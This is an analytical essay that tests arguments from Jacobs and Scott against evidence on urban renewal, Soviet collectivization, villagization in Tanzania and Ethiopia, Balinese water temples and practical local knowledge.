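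Jacobs thought a district needed four things to be lively: more than one main use, short blocks, buildings of varied age (so that some rents stay low), and a dense concentration of people. Her evidence was mostly close observation of streets she admired, so she may have missed counterexamples.

De Nadai, Sebe and colleagues (2016), in *The Death and Life of Great Italian Cities*, tested the four conditions in 374 districts of Bologna, Florence, Milan, Palermo, Rome and Turin. They used mobile internet connections per unit of area on a typical working day in 2014 as a proxy for urban life, and compared them with maps, census data and listings of cafés, shops and other places. A few fixed features, such as the density of jobs and street junctions, accounted for 77% of the variation in activity.

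De Nadai and colleagues concluded that Jacobs's conditions hold in Italy, but their results support this only in part. Mixed land use had no clear effect across the six cities, although the researchers think it mattered in Milan, where functions are more separate than in Rome. Block size had no clear effect either, but districts with more junctions were much busier, and short blocks produce junctions. Older districts were also busier. Among the measures of concentration, job density was the strongest predictor of how busy a district was, while residential density had no clear effect.

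The result for jobs may reflect little more than office workers carrying phones. Jacobs also wanted people on the street at all hours, but a business district that emptied at six could still score well on a daily average. De Nadai and colleagues list the failure to separate day from night among the study's limits. Their model also adds up each feature's separate effect, so it does not test her claim that a district needs all four conditions together. Causation also runs both ways, since cafés attract people and lively places attract cafés. The study gives fair support to her view that a city's layout is related to how busy it is, but phone records cannot show whether anybody would have kept an eye on the girl.

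### How Boston classified the West End

In the 1950s Boston destroyed a neighbourhood much like the ones Jacobs admired, and social scientists studied the residents before and after. The West End was a crowded, mainly Italian American district beside Massachusetts General Hospital, with Polish, Jewish and Irish residents too. Officials designated it a slum in 1953. Ramsden and Smith (2017), in *Remembering the West End*, trace the decision to housing standards developed by the American Public Health Association. Under these standards, a healthy home needed ventilation, heating and sanitation, and had to be free of pests and overcrowding. Surveyors graded dwellings and mapped the results so that a city could select whole areas for treatment.

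This was a sensible proxy for physical health, since the link between bad housing and tuberculosis was well established. But it did not count anything outside the dwelling that residents might miss if they had to move. In 1958 the Boston Redevelopment Authority began demolishing 48 acres of the West End, displacing 2,700 families, or about 7,500 people. An expensive apartment complex called Charles River Park replaced their homes.

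The sociologist Herbert Gans lived in the district for eight months before the removals and kept a diary. He found what he called a "peer group society", in which people's strongest commitments were to a wide circle of relatives and friends. Much of this life took place outdoors, and residents thought of the street as part of home. Commentary's *The Old Neighborhood*, a review of Gans's book *The Urban Villagers*, summarizes his case that the West End was not a slum because it had little crime or drug addiction, most of the buildings were in good condition, and the homes were clean. Gans accepted that the district was crowded and some buildings were dilapidated, but he objected to using these facts to condemn a stable community.

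Gans took a side on the redevelopment. He wanted to send residents and federal officials a draft paper criticizing the plans, but his superior, the psychiatrist Erich Lindemann, resisted. Lindemann, who had studied grief among survivors of a 1942 Boston nightclub fire, saw the demolition as a chance to observe a whole community under stress. Yet Lindemann's research centre also concluded that the West End was highly organized, based on surveys and a second set of fieldwork as well as Gans's diary.

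Lindemann's research director, the psychologist Marc Fried, surveyed residents twice, two years apart. The West End Museum's *Marc Fried and the Human Cost of Urban Renewal* lists some of his questions, such as whether people had felt sad or depressed when they moved, how long the feeling lasted, and how they felt when the buildings came down. The University of Edinburgh's *Grieving for a Lost Home, Revisited*, an essay attacking a British cut in housing benefit, gives his main results. He surveyed nearly 600 people, one of whom told him, "I felt like my heart was taken out of me." After leaving, 73% of those who had earlier reported liking the West End showed severe grief, compared with 34% of those who had disliked it or had mixed feelings.

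Asking people whether they felt sad may have encouraged them to say yes, and a team led by an expert on grief was likely to find grief. Fried also did not compare these families with similar ones who had moved by choice. But he asked people how they felt about the district before they lost it, so nostalgia alone cannot explain why those who had liked it grieved more than twice as often. A minority welcomed the move, mostly people with higher-status jobs.

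The planner Chester Hartman studied the West Enders' housing after they were relocated. *Current Research Relating to Relocation of Families and Businesses*, George Hartman's review for highway officials, reports the results. Housing quality generally improved, as the health standards would have predicted, but overcrowding hardly eased and rent took a larger share of household income. Chester Hartman tentatively concluded that the uprooting might matter far more than the change in housing.

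The same review describes a 1966 study of families displaced from southwest Washington, whose experience differed from that in Boston. Many had disliked moving and missed the old area, but they were generally pleased with their much better surroundings. After five years, on the whole they felt they belonged in the new neighbourhood, and most wanted to stay.

### Urban renewal across the United States

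The West End was one of more than 2,100 projects that the federal government supported under the Housing Act of 1949. A local agency would buy a "blighted" area, using compulsory purchase where owners refused to sell, then clear it and sell the land for redevelopment. Federal grants covered two-thirds, and sometimes three-quarters, of the difference between what the city spent and what it got for the land. Supporters believed that blight spread from street to street and that private developers could not assemble large sites, because one holdout could block a scheme.

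Collins and Shester (2011), in *Slum Clearance and Urban Renewal in the United States*, put the project grants at about $53 billion in 2009 dollars. Projects approved by June 1966, the last date with detailed figures, had cleared or were due to clear more than 400,000 homes, displacing over 300,000 families, about 54% of them nonwhite. Most of the families had little say. Planners intended only about 35% of the cleared land for housing, and another 27% for streets and public rights-of-way. According to *The Fate of Displaced Persons and Families*, anger over displacement eventually moved the programme from demolition towards repairing existing buildings. New funding ended in 1974.

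Most writers on urban renewal have been hostile to it, but few researchers had measured its effect on cities as a whole. Comparing cities directly would mislead because they chose how much to renew. If declining cities cleared the most land, renewal could look harmful even where it had helped. Collins and Shester instead used differences in when cities became eligible. A city could take part only after its state had authorized local agencies to use compulsory purchase for redevelopment, and some states took much longer than others. Dallas, for instance, wanted to join but had to wait for the Texas legislature. Each extra year of eligibility brought a city about $10 more in grants per resident.

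They compared 458 cities in 1980, controlling for region and each city's characteristics in 1950, and used only the differences in funding that the legal delays predicted. An extra $100 in grants per resident raised median family income by 2.4% and the median value of owner-occupied homes by 6.9%. For the median city, which received $122 per resident, the gains were roughly 3% and 8%. Employment and poverty also seemed to improve, but those estimates were imprecise.

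The method assumes that the states that acted early were not already about to prosper. Collins and Shester found that rural counties, which received little or no benefit from urban renewal, did no better in those states than elsewhere. They also found no sign that heavily funded cities had ended up with fewer black residents or a much better-educated population, as they might have if renewal had simply driven poor people out. But nearly all the northeastern and midwestern states had acted promptly, so the estimates depend mainly on cities elsewhere and are a weak guide to Boston. The gains were also much weaker across whole counties, which suggests that some of the growth may have come at the suburbs' expense.

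Fried's findings could all be true without showing up in these results. The people cleared from the West End were about 1% of Boston's population, so even lifelong misery among them would hardly have changed a citywide median. The census figures do not track displaced families to their new homes or record the loss of a friend or a trusted shopkeeper. Rising property values benefit homeowners but may mean higher rent for tenants. *How to evaluate estate renewal*, from What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evidence on local economic policy, adds that citywide figures miss harm from displacement between neighbourhoods. Richer households might also have replaced poorer ones of the same ethnic group and education.

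Collins and Shester caution that their results do not make the losses of displaced people unimportant. Renewal probably made many cities somewhat richer, but it also seriously harmed many of the people it moved, and the programme had no way to weigh the gains against the harm.

### Pruitt-Igoe

Pruitt-Igoe, a public housing project in St. Louis, is the most famous failure of modernist housing in the United States, but it is a poor test of Jacobs's argument. It had 33 eleven-storey blocks with nearly 2,900 flats, and its first tenants arrived in 1954. By the late 1960s many flats were empty, and vandalism and crime were severe. The authorities began to blow up the blocks in 1972, and the architecture critic Charles Jencks later called this the death of modern architecture.

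In *Defensible Space* (1972), the architect Oscar Newman blamed the design. Lifts stopped only at every third floor, so tenants had to use stairwells and galleries that nobody watched and that belonged to nobody in particular. Newman pointed to Carr Square Village, a low-rise project across the street with similar tenants, which had stayed full and largely free of trouble.

Katharine Bristol, an architectural historian, rejected this explanation in *The Pruitt-Igoe Myth* (1991). Federal officials had held down construction costs, and the housing authority had to pay for maintenance out of rents. St. Louis lost more than a quarter of its population between 1950 and 1970. As flats emptied, rent income fell and repairs stopped, which drove out more tenants. Bristol also stressed racial segregation and the poverty of the remaining tenants, and thought that blaming the architect excused the policymakers.

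New York's public housing towers of the same period stayed full, so tall blocks on open ground do not always fail. Carr Square's row houses outlasted the towers in the same shrinking city, probably because lifts and shared corridors are expensive to maintain and row houses have few of them. When the money ran out, the towers became unlivable first.

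## Villagers moved into planned settlements and collective farms

Families who left Boston's West End lost their neighbours, but most could still travel to the same jobs. A farmer who has to move also loses a workplace and years of knowledge about what grows in which field. In the twentieth century several governments moved millions of farmers, or merged their land and animals into collective farms, and promised more food and better services in return. Scott examines three of these programmes, in the Soviet Union, Tanzania and Ethiopia, in his sixth and seventh chapters. He judges that all three failed as farming, but he calls Soviet collectivization "a qualified success" from the state's point of view because it let the government take grain and control the villages. That description fits the Tanzanian and Ethiopian programmes much less well.

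### Soviet collective farms and grain deliveries

In May 1928 Stalin said the aim was to replace small, backward peasant farms with big public ones that would use machines and science to produce as much grain as possible for the market. He also needed grain quickly, to feed the growing factory towns and to pay for imported machinery. Before the revolution, landlords and large peasant farms had grown nearly three-quarters of the grain that reached the market. Peasants had since divided up that land, and they ate more of what they grew. When the state offered them a fifth of the market price in 1928, many withheld their grain, and officials resumed seizing it.

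Forced collectivization began in late 1929. Peasants had to hand over their land, animals and tools and work together under a farm's managers. Stalin sent 25,000 party members from the towns to make them join. Officials called anyone who resisted a *kulak*, or rich peasant, whatever that person owned, and deported or shot many of them. By the summer of 1932, more than 60% of rural households belonged to collective farms, and more than half of the country's livestock had been slaughtered, including many of the animals that pulled the ploughs. Near Velikie Luki, in the west, planners divided 80,000 hectares on a map into 32 equal squares, one for each collective farm, and ignored the villages, rivers and swamps inside them.

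Officials counted grain deliveries above all else. They based each farm's quota on the needs of the national plan and an unreliable estimate of the harvest. A farm that met its quota could expect a higher one the next year. The economist Natalya Naumenko explains in *Stalin's Famine* that collective farms made collection easier because an official could search one shared granary instead of a hundred households. The state could then take everything above bare subsistence, which left peasants little reason to grow more.

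The government hid the result by inflating the published harvest figures to advertise collectivization. Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024), in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, calculated better figures using a secret report for top officials, which gave the share of each harvest that the state had collected. They divided the grain in state hands by that share to get the size of the harvest. Their figures for Ukraine are below, with percentages calculated from them.

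| Harvest year | Grain grown (million tonnes) | Grain the state took (million tonnes) | Share taken | Left per rural person per day (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928 | 14.9 | 2.0 | 13% | 1.44 |
| 1929 | 18.7 | 5.3 | 28% | 1.48 |
| 1930 | 23.2 | 7.7 | 33% | 1.69 |
| 1931 | 16.8 | 7.3 | 43% | 1.04 |
| 1932 | 9.1 | 4.2 | 46% | 0.54 |
| 1933 | 16.3 | 6.1 | 37% | 1.12 |

Between 1930 and 1931 the harvest fell by 28%, but the state took only 5% less. In 1932 it cut its demands heavily and still took nearly half of a very poor crop. By Soviet guidelines, a population doing farm work needed about 0.78 kilograms of grain per person a day. (Scott writes that the state confiscated roughly 63% of the whole Soviet harvest in 1931. That looks too high, given that it took 43% in Ukraine, one of its main targets.)

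The historians Sheila Fitzpatrick and Robert Conquest, who disagree about much else, both regard taking grain as the main purpose of collectivization. The figures support them up to 1931, but comparisons with 1928 exaggerate the gain because that was an unusually bad year for the collectors. They took 4.0 million tonnes from Ukraine in 1927, before collectivization, and only 4.2 million in 1932. Where they had left too little food, peasants had eaten their seed grain, which reduced the next year's harvest. The longer record better supports the two historians' view, since deliveries recovered and the system lasted for about sixty years. China's leaders later built similar communes.

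### The famine of 1932–33

Estimates of the famine's death toll range from 5 million to 10.8 million across the Soviet Union, including 2.6 to 3.9 million in Ukraine and 1 to 1.5 million in Kazakhstan. Historians disagree about how much the weather contributed and whether Stalin intended people to starve.

In *The Years of Hunger*, Davies and Wheatcroft (2004) attribute the bad harvests of 1931 and 1932 largely to natural conditions. They think that there was an absolute shortage of grain by the spring of 1932 and that the famine was an unintended result of policy. Conquest, the best-known advocate of the view that the famine was man-made, told them he did not think Stalin had consciously intended it either. The Russian historians Viktor Danilov and I. E. Zelenin called it an "organised famine", but they too accepted that Stalin had not wanted one.

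Naumenko gives the weather much less weight. In her data, weather does not predict the fall in Ukraine's harvest, so she concludes that collectivization must have caused it. This conclusion is a little hasty, because plant disease and pests could also have cut the crop without showing up clearly in weather records. Her other evidence is stronger. Among Ukrainian districts with similar soils, past output and weather, the more collectivized ones had more deaths. The Soviet harvest of 1932 was also about as large as that of 1936, and no mass starvation followed the 1936 harvest.

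Ukraine could probably have fed itself. Markevich and colleagues calculate that if its grain had stayed there, its urban and rural population would have had 0.79 kilograms per person per day. That is barely above the guideline, and some of it was needed as seed for the next crop. But the guideline allows for heavy work, so people can survive on less. In 1921–22, famine had struck regions with less than about 0.63 kilograms. The other republics had about a kilogram per person without any Ukrainian grain.

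Markevich and colleagues also found a pattern that a narrow grain target cannot explain. Among provinces with similar farming conditions and similar shares of townspeople, deaths in 1933 rose steeply with the share of ethnic Ukrainians. An entirely Ukrainian province would have had 51 more deaths per thousand people than one with no Ukrainians, when the normal death rate was about 21 per thousand. The pattern held in Russia and Belarus too. Officials took more grain from provinces with more Ukrainians even where harvests were similar, which accounts for roughly half of the effect. If only tonnes had mattered, grain from Russian villages would have counted equally. Naumenko adds that no known document shows Stalin ordering this, and that the statistics cannot distinguish his bias from that of local officials.

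The leadership knew that people were starving. When the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov wrote to Stalin about hunger along the Don, Stalin answered that the peasants were waging a "quiet" war against Soviet power. In January 1933 Moscow closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus so that peasants could not leave to look for food.

After the famine the government made quotas more predictable by tying them to the area each farm had to sow, and it allowed families to keep gardens and a few animals. Collective farms grew wheat and other grains fairly well, but households produced most of the fruit, vegetables and eggs on tiny private plots. According to Scott, yields per hectare of many crops stayed at or below the level of the 1920s for the next half-century. Collectivization therefore failed in its own aim of raising output.

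### Tanzania's planned villages

Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, had gentler aims. At independence in 1961, about eleven million of the country's twelve million rural people lived in scattered homesteads. Nyerere told parliament in 1962 that unless they moved into villages, the government could not give them schools, hospitals, clean water or tractors. From 1967 he also promoted *ujamaa* villages, socialist cooperatives that people would join by choice. Too few people joined, and in December 1973 he made living in a village compulsory.

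Officials now competed to report the most villages and villagers. One had planned to go slowly but dropped that plan after hearing that a rival region had almost finished. Nyerere announced that two million people were living in villages in 1973, 9.1 million in June 1975 and later 13 million, and that about 70% of Tanzanians had moved to new homes in three years. The 70% figure is probably much too high. Scott says only that at least five million people moved, and in some areas officials had registered existing settlements as planned villages, so the village totals could include people who had not moved.

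Many of those who moved had no choice. Soldiers and militia loaded families onto trucks. Officials threatened to withhold famine relief from people who refused to move, and burned houses so that nobody could go back. Nyerere admitted that there had been brutality but denied that it was typical. The campaign in Tanzania was still far less violent than Soviet collectivization.

Planners preferred to put the new houses in straight rows along main roads, where officials could easily reach them. One household had to take its house down and rebuild it fifty feet away to meet the surveyor's line. Farmers had chosen their old sites to be close to water and firewood, and near enough to their fields to guard them against animals and pests. A farmer whose field is five kilometres from home has to walk for more than two hours a day, and nobody is there to protect the crop at night. About 60% of the new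 villages stood on semi-arid land that could not support permanent cultivation, so people had to walk a long way to usable plots. Some families had depended on farming land that flooded every year, and they received poor soil on higher ground in its place. Crowding also helped cholera and livestock diseases spread. Farmers understood the conditions in the places they had left, but this practical local knowledge, or metis, was much less useful on unfamiliar soil.

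Food ran short soon afterwards. In *The Fate of Africa* (2005), excerpted on the blog Far Outliers (2008), the historian Martin Meredith puts the cereal deficit for 1974–77 at more than a million tons. He writes that villagization brought the country close to catastrophe and that drought made matters worse.

*Tanzania in the 1970s*, a retrospective in the newspaper The Citizen, also mentions a severe drought in 1973 and 1974. But according to a United Nations University study, Andrew Coulson, a historian of Tanzania's economy, thinks the decade's rainfall figures do not support drought as the explanation. Those figures do not rule drought out, because rainfall over a decade can look normal even if the rains failed in one or two planting seasons. World oil prices jumped after 1973, which used up foreign currency the government needed to import food, but this does not explain why the country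 had to import so much.

The timing also suggests that the new villages were only part of the cause of Tanzania's food problems in the 1970s. The country was already importing large amounts of food in 1973, and the general order to move came only in December. Another United Nations University page records that farm output had stagnated throughout the 1960s. *Politics and the Food Production Crisis in Tanzania*, a hostile account from the 1980s, concedes an "apparent" recovery between 1976 and 1979, when most people were still in the villages. The crisis returned in 1980, after a war with Uganda and a second rise in oil prices. The upheaval of moving probably did make the shortage of 1974–75 considerably worse.

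Nyerere did deliver many of the services. Primary school enrolment rose from well under half of children around 1970 to more than nine-tenths by 1980, and many villages got a clinic or a clean water supply. Bringing families together made sense for this purpose, because a school for 250 families is cheaper to build when they live close together than when they are spread over a wide area. But bringing them together did not require burning houses or choosing dry roadside sites. Some families had moved peacefully in return for services, though they tried to get the promise in writing first.

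Scott thinks officials also wanted control, and the ruling party's treatment of communal villages in the Ruvuma region strongly supports this. From 1960, young party activists had set up fifteen such villages of their own, and Nyerere had held one up as a model. When the authorities ordered each family there to grow an acre of tobacco, the villagers protested that it took too much work and made no profit. In 1968 the party banned the villagers' association and seized its assets, which it had little reason to do if it wanted only cooperative farming.

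But Tanzania's government extracted very little. Villagers neglected the communal fields for their own plots, smuggled crops and sometimes left. The state ended up importing grain for the countryside.

### Villagization in Ethiopia

In the mid-1980s the military government of Mengistu Haile Mariam ran two relocation programmes in Ethiopia. Villagization gathered scattered households into new villages, usually in the same area, while resettlement moved people from the northern highlands to distant parts of the south and west. Cultural Survival's *Resettlement and Villagization* reports that the government planned to relocate 33 to 37 million people in total, nearly the whole rural population.

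Mengistu argued that scattered farmers could not build socialism or rise above subsistence. By March 1986 the government claimed to have settled 4.6 million people in 4,500 villages. Surveyors followed a single plan that allotted a thousand people to each village and a thousand square metres to each household. They preferred flat, cleared sites because these were easier to lay out.

Refugees who fled to Somalia described a different purpose. In Cultural Survival's *Refugees Flee Ethiopian Collectivization*, they say that officials registered their animals, crops and tools and then nationalized them. Others told interviewers that the new villages made it easier to watch people and to take boys for the army. People who flee a policy are likely to be its harshest critics, but a register of every household's animals would have helped a government that wanted to seize them. The army had also used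 "protected villages" in the south-east between 1979 and 1984. Human Rights Watch judges that this campaign largely defeated the rebels there but caused famine among much of the population.

The effect of villagization on harvests is harder to judge because drought and war affected the same years. Scott considers villagization more destructive than Tanzania's programme, but his most detailed example is of resettlement. A farmer from Tigray in the north, who had grown about fifteen crops a season, became an unskilled labourer after being resettled in the south-western lowlands.

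### Resettlement during the Ethiopian famine

The government began resettlement in November 1984, presenting it as famine relief and aiming to move 1.5 million people. Famine was already widespread in the north by then, so Scott overstates the role of resettlement when he attributes much of the famine to it. Tufts University's *Ethiopia*, a history of mass killings there, also blames the government's farming policies and its military offensives in the north, which made poor harvests much deadlier.

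The government's own relief commission had warned against a large resettlement programme. *Resettlement*, a chapter of a 1991 Human Rights Watch report, describes an earlier, smaller programme that moved 187,000 people over ten years. In 1984, 70,000 of them still needed food aid. The commission halted and reviewed the programme, and in September 1984 it recommended resettling people slowly and on a small scale, using oxen instead of tractors. Two months later the government began a large, rapid programme. It chose most of the sites within three weeks, without surveying soil or water, and Mengistu picked one of the worst from a helicopter.

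Each northern district had a quota of settlers to supply, and officials filled it with whoever was easiest to reach. In the province of Wollo, 56% of the settlers of 1984–85 came from two districts near good roads. Only 13% came from Wag and Lasta, where the famine was much worse. Some hungry people volunteered, but soldiers also rounded up families who had come to relief centres for food. After soldiers took 600 people from the town of Korem in October 1985, at least 12,000 others fled the shelter there, so the programme drove starving people away from aid.

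Human Rights Watch puts the number resettled by 1988 at about 600,000, while Cultural Survival gives 800,000 by March 1986. Human Rights Watch estimated deaths by comparing settlers' death rates, which were at least 100 per thousand, with the rates they would have faced at home. It counted about 14,000 deaths among the half who came from famine areas, excluding those the famine would have caused anyway, and about 31,000 among the other half. It added a guess of 5,000 for people who died trying to escape. The total of 50,000 is a deliberate minimum, and the highest assumptions would more than double it. The full report, *Evil Days*, holds Mengistu's government directly responsible for at least half a million civilian deaths, so resettlement probably accounts for a minority of them.

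Resettlement failed to produce enough food. The settlements needed relief every year from 1985 to 1991, even in years when the settlers' home districts could feed themselves. The programme cost at least $120 million in its first four years. The government eventually had to let settlers go back to farming small plots with oxen.

Resettlement made some military sense because it removed people from areas that supported the northern rebels. Human Rights Watch records that the government also recruited settlers into a militia to police the camps and the people living nearby. But the quotas took most of Wollo's settlers from districts without an insurgency, and local anger at the new settlements increased support for rebels in the south and west. Mengistu abandoned villagization in 1990 as the government was losing the war, and many farmers took their houses apart and carried them back to their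 old land.

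## Practical knowledge that formal rules leave out

Farmers in Tanzania's planned villages knew a great deal about land they no longer farmed. Scott describes this kind of practical knowledge in his ninth chapter and calls it metis, after a Greek word for the cunning of Odysseus. It is useful in situations that are similar but never identical, and people can only partly put it into words. A ship's captain can cross an ocean using general rules of navigation, but hands over to a local pilot at a large port. The pilot knows that port's sandbars, currents and traffic, and much of this knowledge would be useless in the next port.

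Metis can be precise. According to legend, a Native American named Squanto told European settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. An almanac might recommend 20 May, but a farmer has to adjust that date for altitude, latitude and distance from the sea. Oak leaves respond to local conditions each spring. The advice is not mysterious, since a botanist could get much the same answer by measuring soil temperature.

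Some metis can become a rule once somebody works out what the expert is responding to. Scott repeats a second-hand story about a doctor who was unusually good at diagnosing early syphilis but could not say how. Two colleagues watched the doctor's examinations for weeks before they all realized that the clue was a slight tremor in the patients' eyes, which other doctors could then look for.

### When workers follow every rule

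Trade unions have long exploited the gap between written rules and real work. In a work-to-rule strike, employees stay on the job but follow every regulation to the letter and do nothing outside their job descriptions, which slows the work drastically. During a long dispute at Caterpillar, the American maker of heavy equipment, workers went back to the procedures that the company's engineers had specified and dropped the quicker ones they had devised themselves. Each rule may be sensible on its own, but the people who wrote the rules could not foresee every worn part or late delivery, and they rarely said which rule should give way when two conflict. Experienced workers settle such questions throughout the day without consulting anyone.

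Strikers want the work to go badly, however, so they withhold goodwill as well as know-how. Scott's account of automated machine tools separates the two more clearly. Managers hoped that numerical control, which guides a cutting tool by a stored program, would free them from relying on skilled machinists. Early systems could not adjust for a worn tool or an irregular piece of metal, and one operator complained that they could produce only scrap automatically. Engineers have since turned a good deal of the machinist's skill into rules, and computer-controlled machines now do much of the world's precision cutting, though they still need people to set them up and notice when something sounds wrong. Scott treats the early failure as final, a judgement that was already out of date when he wrote.

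### Hayek, Polanyi and the case for markets

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner could never gather the facts needed to run an economy, because they are scattered among millions of people and soon go out of date. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for half-empty steamers. Prices let people act on such facts without anyone having to gather them in one place. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, though few of them know about the mine.

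The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi was interested in skills that people have but cannot fully describe. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). In an earlier book he worked out the rule that cyclists follow to stay upright. For a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the turn must vary inversely with the square of the speed, so a cyclist going half as fast has to turn four times as sharply. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not help a beginner.

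Hayek's shipper knows facts about the day's opportunities that he could explain over the telephone. Polanyi's example is riding a bicycle, a skill nobody can learn from an explanation alone. Scott's examples are mostly closer to Polanyi's. Prices can convey a fact such as the scarcity of tin, but not a skill.

Scott agrees with Hayek that planners cannot know enough, but he rejects Hayek's conclusion that markets should do most of the coordinating. One of his reasons is that large companies simplify as readily as states when it is profitable. In the chicken industry, for example, a company supplies a farmer with chicks and dictates the building, the feed and the timetable, so that one inspector with a checklist can supervise a hundred farms. The farmer bears the risk on the land and buildings but has little more control over the working day than an assembly-line worker. Scott also argues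 that markets depend on things they cannot create, such as trust between strangers and a functioning ecosystem.

The economist Brad DeLong, reviewing the book, thought Scott had largely repeated Hayek's argument without admitting it. Hayek's followers have a good answer to the chicken farms, which is that a company that simplifies too far loses money and rivals can replace it, while a ministry can carry on for decades. Scott half concedes this when he writes that for capitalists "simplification must pay". But competition puts pressure on a company only over losses that appear in its own accounts. A firm that poisons a river it does not own can stay profitable, so competition corrects mistakes about raising chickens much better than it protects unmeasured values.

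### Bali's water temples

Rice farmers on the Indonesian island of Bali coordinated their planting for centuries through meetings, without prices or a ministry to direct them. Their fields are terraced into hillsides, and channels carry river water from the higher fields to the lower ones. Neighbouring farmers belong to an association called a *subak*, and groups of subaks share temples dedicated to gods of farming and water. *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback* (Lansing and Miller, 2004) describes a group of ten subaks, covering 350 hectares, whose representatives meet at a temple once a year to agree on a planting schedule.

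The schedule has to balance the risk of water shortages against the risk of pests. Farmers need the most water at the start of a season, when they soak the dry fields, so if everybody plants at once there may not be enough. If they plant at different times, rats, insects and plant diseases can move from harvested fields to growing ones and never run out of food. When a large enough area lies fallow at the same time, most of the pests die. In field data, pest losses were about 1% where farmers harvested together and more than 50% where they cropped continually.

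In the early 1970s Indonesia was struggling to feed its growing population, and fast-maturing rice varieties had helped prevent famine in India. On the advice of Asian Development Bank consultants, the government required Balinese farmers to grow two or three crops of the new rice a year. According to *Old Ways Restored after 'Experts' Fail*, a 1994 *Boston Globe* article, farmers had to plant as often as they could, and the government subsidized fertilizer and pesticides. The farmers kept up their temple ceremonies but abandoned the temples' schedules. By 1977 the new varieties covered 70% of the terraces in south-central Bali.

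The number of crops a year is a poor proxy for the amount of rice a farmer harvests. If all crops were the same size before losses, two coordinated crops with 1% losses would give 1.98 full harvests, while three uncoordinated crops with 50% losses would give 1.5.

District offices soon reported "chaos in the water scheduling" and pest outbreaks. Officials introduced a variety that resisted the brown planthopper, a sap-sucking insect, but a virus overwhelmed it. The next variety resisted the virus but succumbed to a fungus. Output fell sharply between 1982 and 1985, and some areas lost nearly the whole crop. Farmers remember the period as *poso*, a time of hunger and failed harvests.

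Lansing and Miller use a simple game to explain why farmers had cooperated before. Two farmers, one upstream of the other, each choose between two planting dates. If they choose the same date, the upstream farmer gets a full harvest and the downstream farmer loses a share δ to water shortage. If they choose different dates, each loses a share ρ to pests. The upstream farmer always prefers the same date, while the downstream farmer prefers it only if ρ is larger than δ.

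Suppose that δ is 25% and ρ is 20%. The downstream farmer would rather plant separately and harvest 80% than plant together and harvest 75%. But the upstream farmer can let some extra water past, giving up 8% of a full harvest so that the downstream farmer loses only 17%. If they then plant together, the upstream farmer harvests 92% and the downstream farmer 83%, both more than they would get by planting apart. A farmer with first claim on the water therefore has a selfish reason to share it. Where both want to plant together, the temple meeting needs no power to punish anyone, because its main purpose is to set a date.

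The anthropologist Stephen Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer had already published a much more detailed computer simulation in 1993. It covers 172 subaks along two rivers and calculates water flows, crop growth and the spread of pests. At the end of each simulated year, if any of a subak's four closest neighbours had a better harvest, the subak copies the schedule of the neighbour with the best one. Within ten simulated years, the subaks settled into blocks that planted together, much as the real temple groups do. Average harvests rose and became more equal. When the simulation included few pests, the subaks hardly coordinated. The simulated subaks had no information about the river as a whole, so farmers could have developed the real schedules without understanding the whole river either.

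Lansing and Kremer also compared seven ways of organizing the planting, from one schedule for everybody to a separate schedule for each subak. The temple system did best with both the old and new rice. The simulation's predicted harvests correlated at about 0.9 with real ones, but that test used only two harvests, both in 1989, several years after the worst losses.

Lansing and Miller call the events of the 1970s and 1980s a natural experiment, but the government had changed the rice, the chemicals and the schedules at about the same time. Critics such as the anthropologist Andrew Vayda have pointed out that pesticides also kill the insects that eat pests. Planthoppers also devastated rice on Java, where farmers had no such temples. Indonesia banned 57 insecticides from rice fields in 1986, which may explain some of the recovery. Settle and colleagues (1996) found that planting together controlled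 pests on Java over 10 to 100 hectares but worked poorly over thousands of hectares after a long fallow, apparently because the pests' natural enemies recovered too late. Still, abandoning the schedules probably caused much of the damage in Bali, since it can explain the chaos in irrigation as well as the pests.

Lansing had tried to explain the temples to the Asian Development Bank, whose officials paid little attention until he and Kremer had a simulation to show them. The bank later admitted its error, and Lansing began working with Indonesian officials to fit the new rice into the old schedules.

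### Discretion and monitoring in public agencies

If practical knowledge matters this much, organizations that let their staff use judgement should often do better than those that supervise them closely. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2013) tested this in the Nigerian civil service. Rasul and Rogger used independent engineering assessments of 4,700 projects, mostly construction such as roads and buildings, and surveyed management practices in the 63 organizations responsible. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in officials' autonomy was associated with 18% higher completion rates, while the same increase in incentives and monitoring was associated with rates about 14% lower.

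The link with autonomy was stronger in organizations where more officials reported seeing corruption, according to a summary by IGC (2014), a research centre that supports work on economic growth. This is surprising, because discretion gives dishonest officials more room to abuse their position. Perhaps close supervision gave corrupt superiors more chances to interfere.

These results are correlations. An organization may tighten monitoring because its projects are already going badly, and good managers may both trust their staff and hire better people. The 4,700 projects also came from only 63 organizations, so they provide less independent evidence about management practices than their number suggests.

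In *Navigation by Judgment* (2018), the public management scholar Dan Honig compared more than 14,000 aid projects run by nine agencies. In less predictable countries, success ratings held up better at agencies that gave their field staff more freedom. The advantage was clearest in work that is hard to check from a distance, such as reforming a ministry, and smaller or absent in work such as road building. Most of the ratings came from the agencies' own evaluations. Honig compared how ratings changed within each agency, so an agency would not look better just because it rated its projects generously. But nine agencies is a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides the freedom they gave field staff.

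Rasul and Rogger found an advantage for autonomy in construction, where Honig's results would suggest little or none. Supervision by a competent head office may be quite different from supervision by a corrupt one. The two studies give good reason to doubt that more monitoring always helps, but because neither assigned discretion at random, they don't show what would happen if a particular ministry loosened its controls.

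### When custom is wrong

Long practice can also preserve mistakes. Colostrum, the thick first milk, is rich in antibodies, but in parts of South Asia and Africa older women have traditionally advised new mothers to throw it away because they think it dirty or harmful. Karen Edmond and colleagues (2006) followed 10,947 babies in rural Ghana and found that those who started breastfeeding after the first day were about 2.4 times as likely to die within the month as those who started earlier. Some babies may have started late because they were already sick, but the researchers tried to allow for this.

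A midwife could hardly learn this from experience, because most babies survive either way and the difference becomes clear only across thousands of births. A farmer who plants maize too early finds out within weeks. Metis is most reliable when people can quickly and clearly see the results of their actions. Counting can also show that a custom works. Before vaccination, healers in India, China and elsewhere deliberately gave people a mild case of smallpox using material from old sores. Scott reports that 1 to 3% of these patients died, while epidemics killed one or two in every six people.

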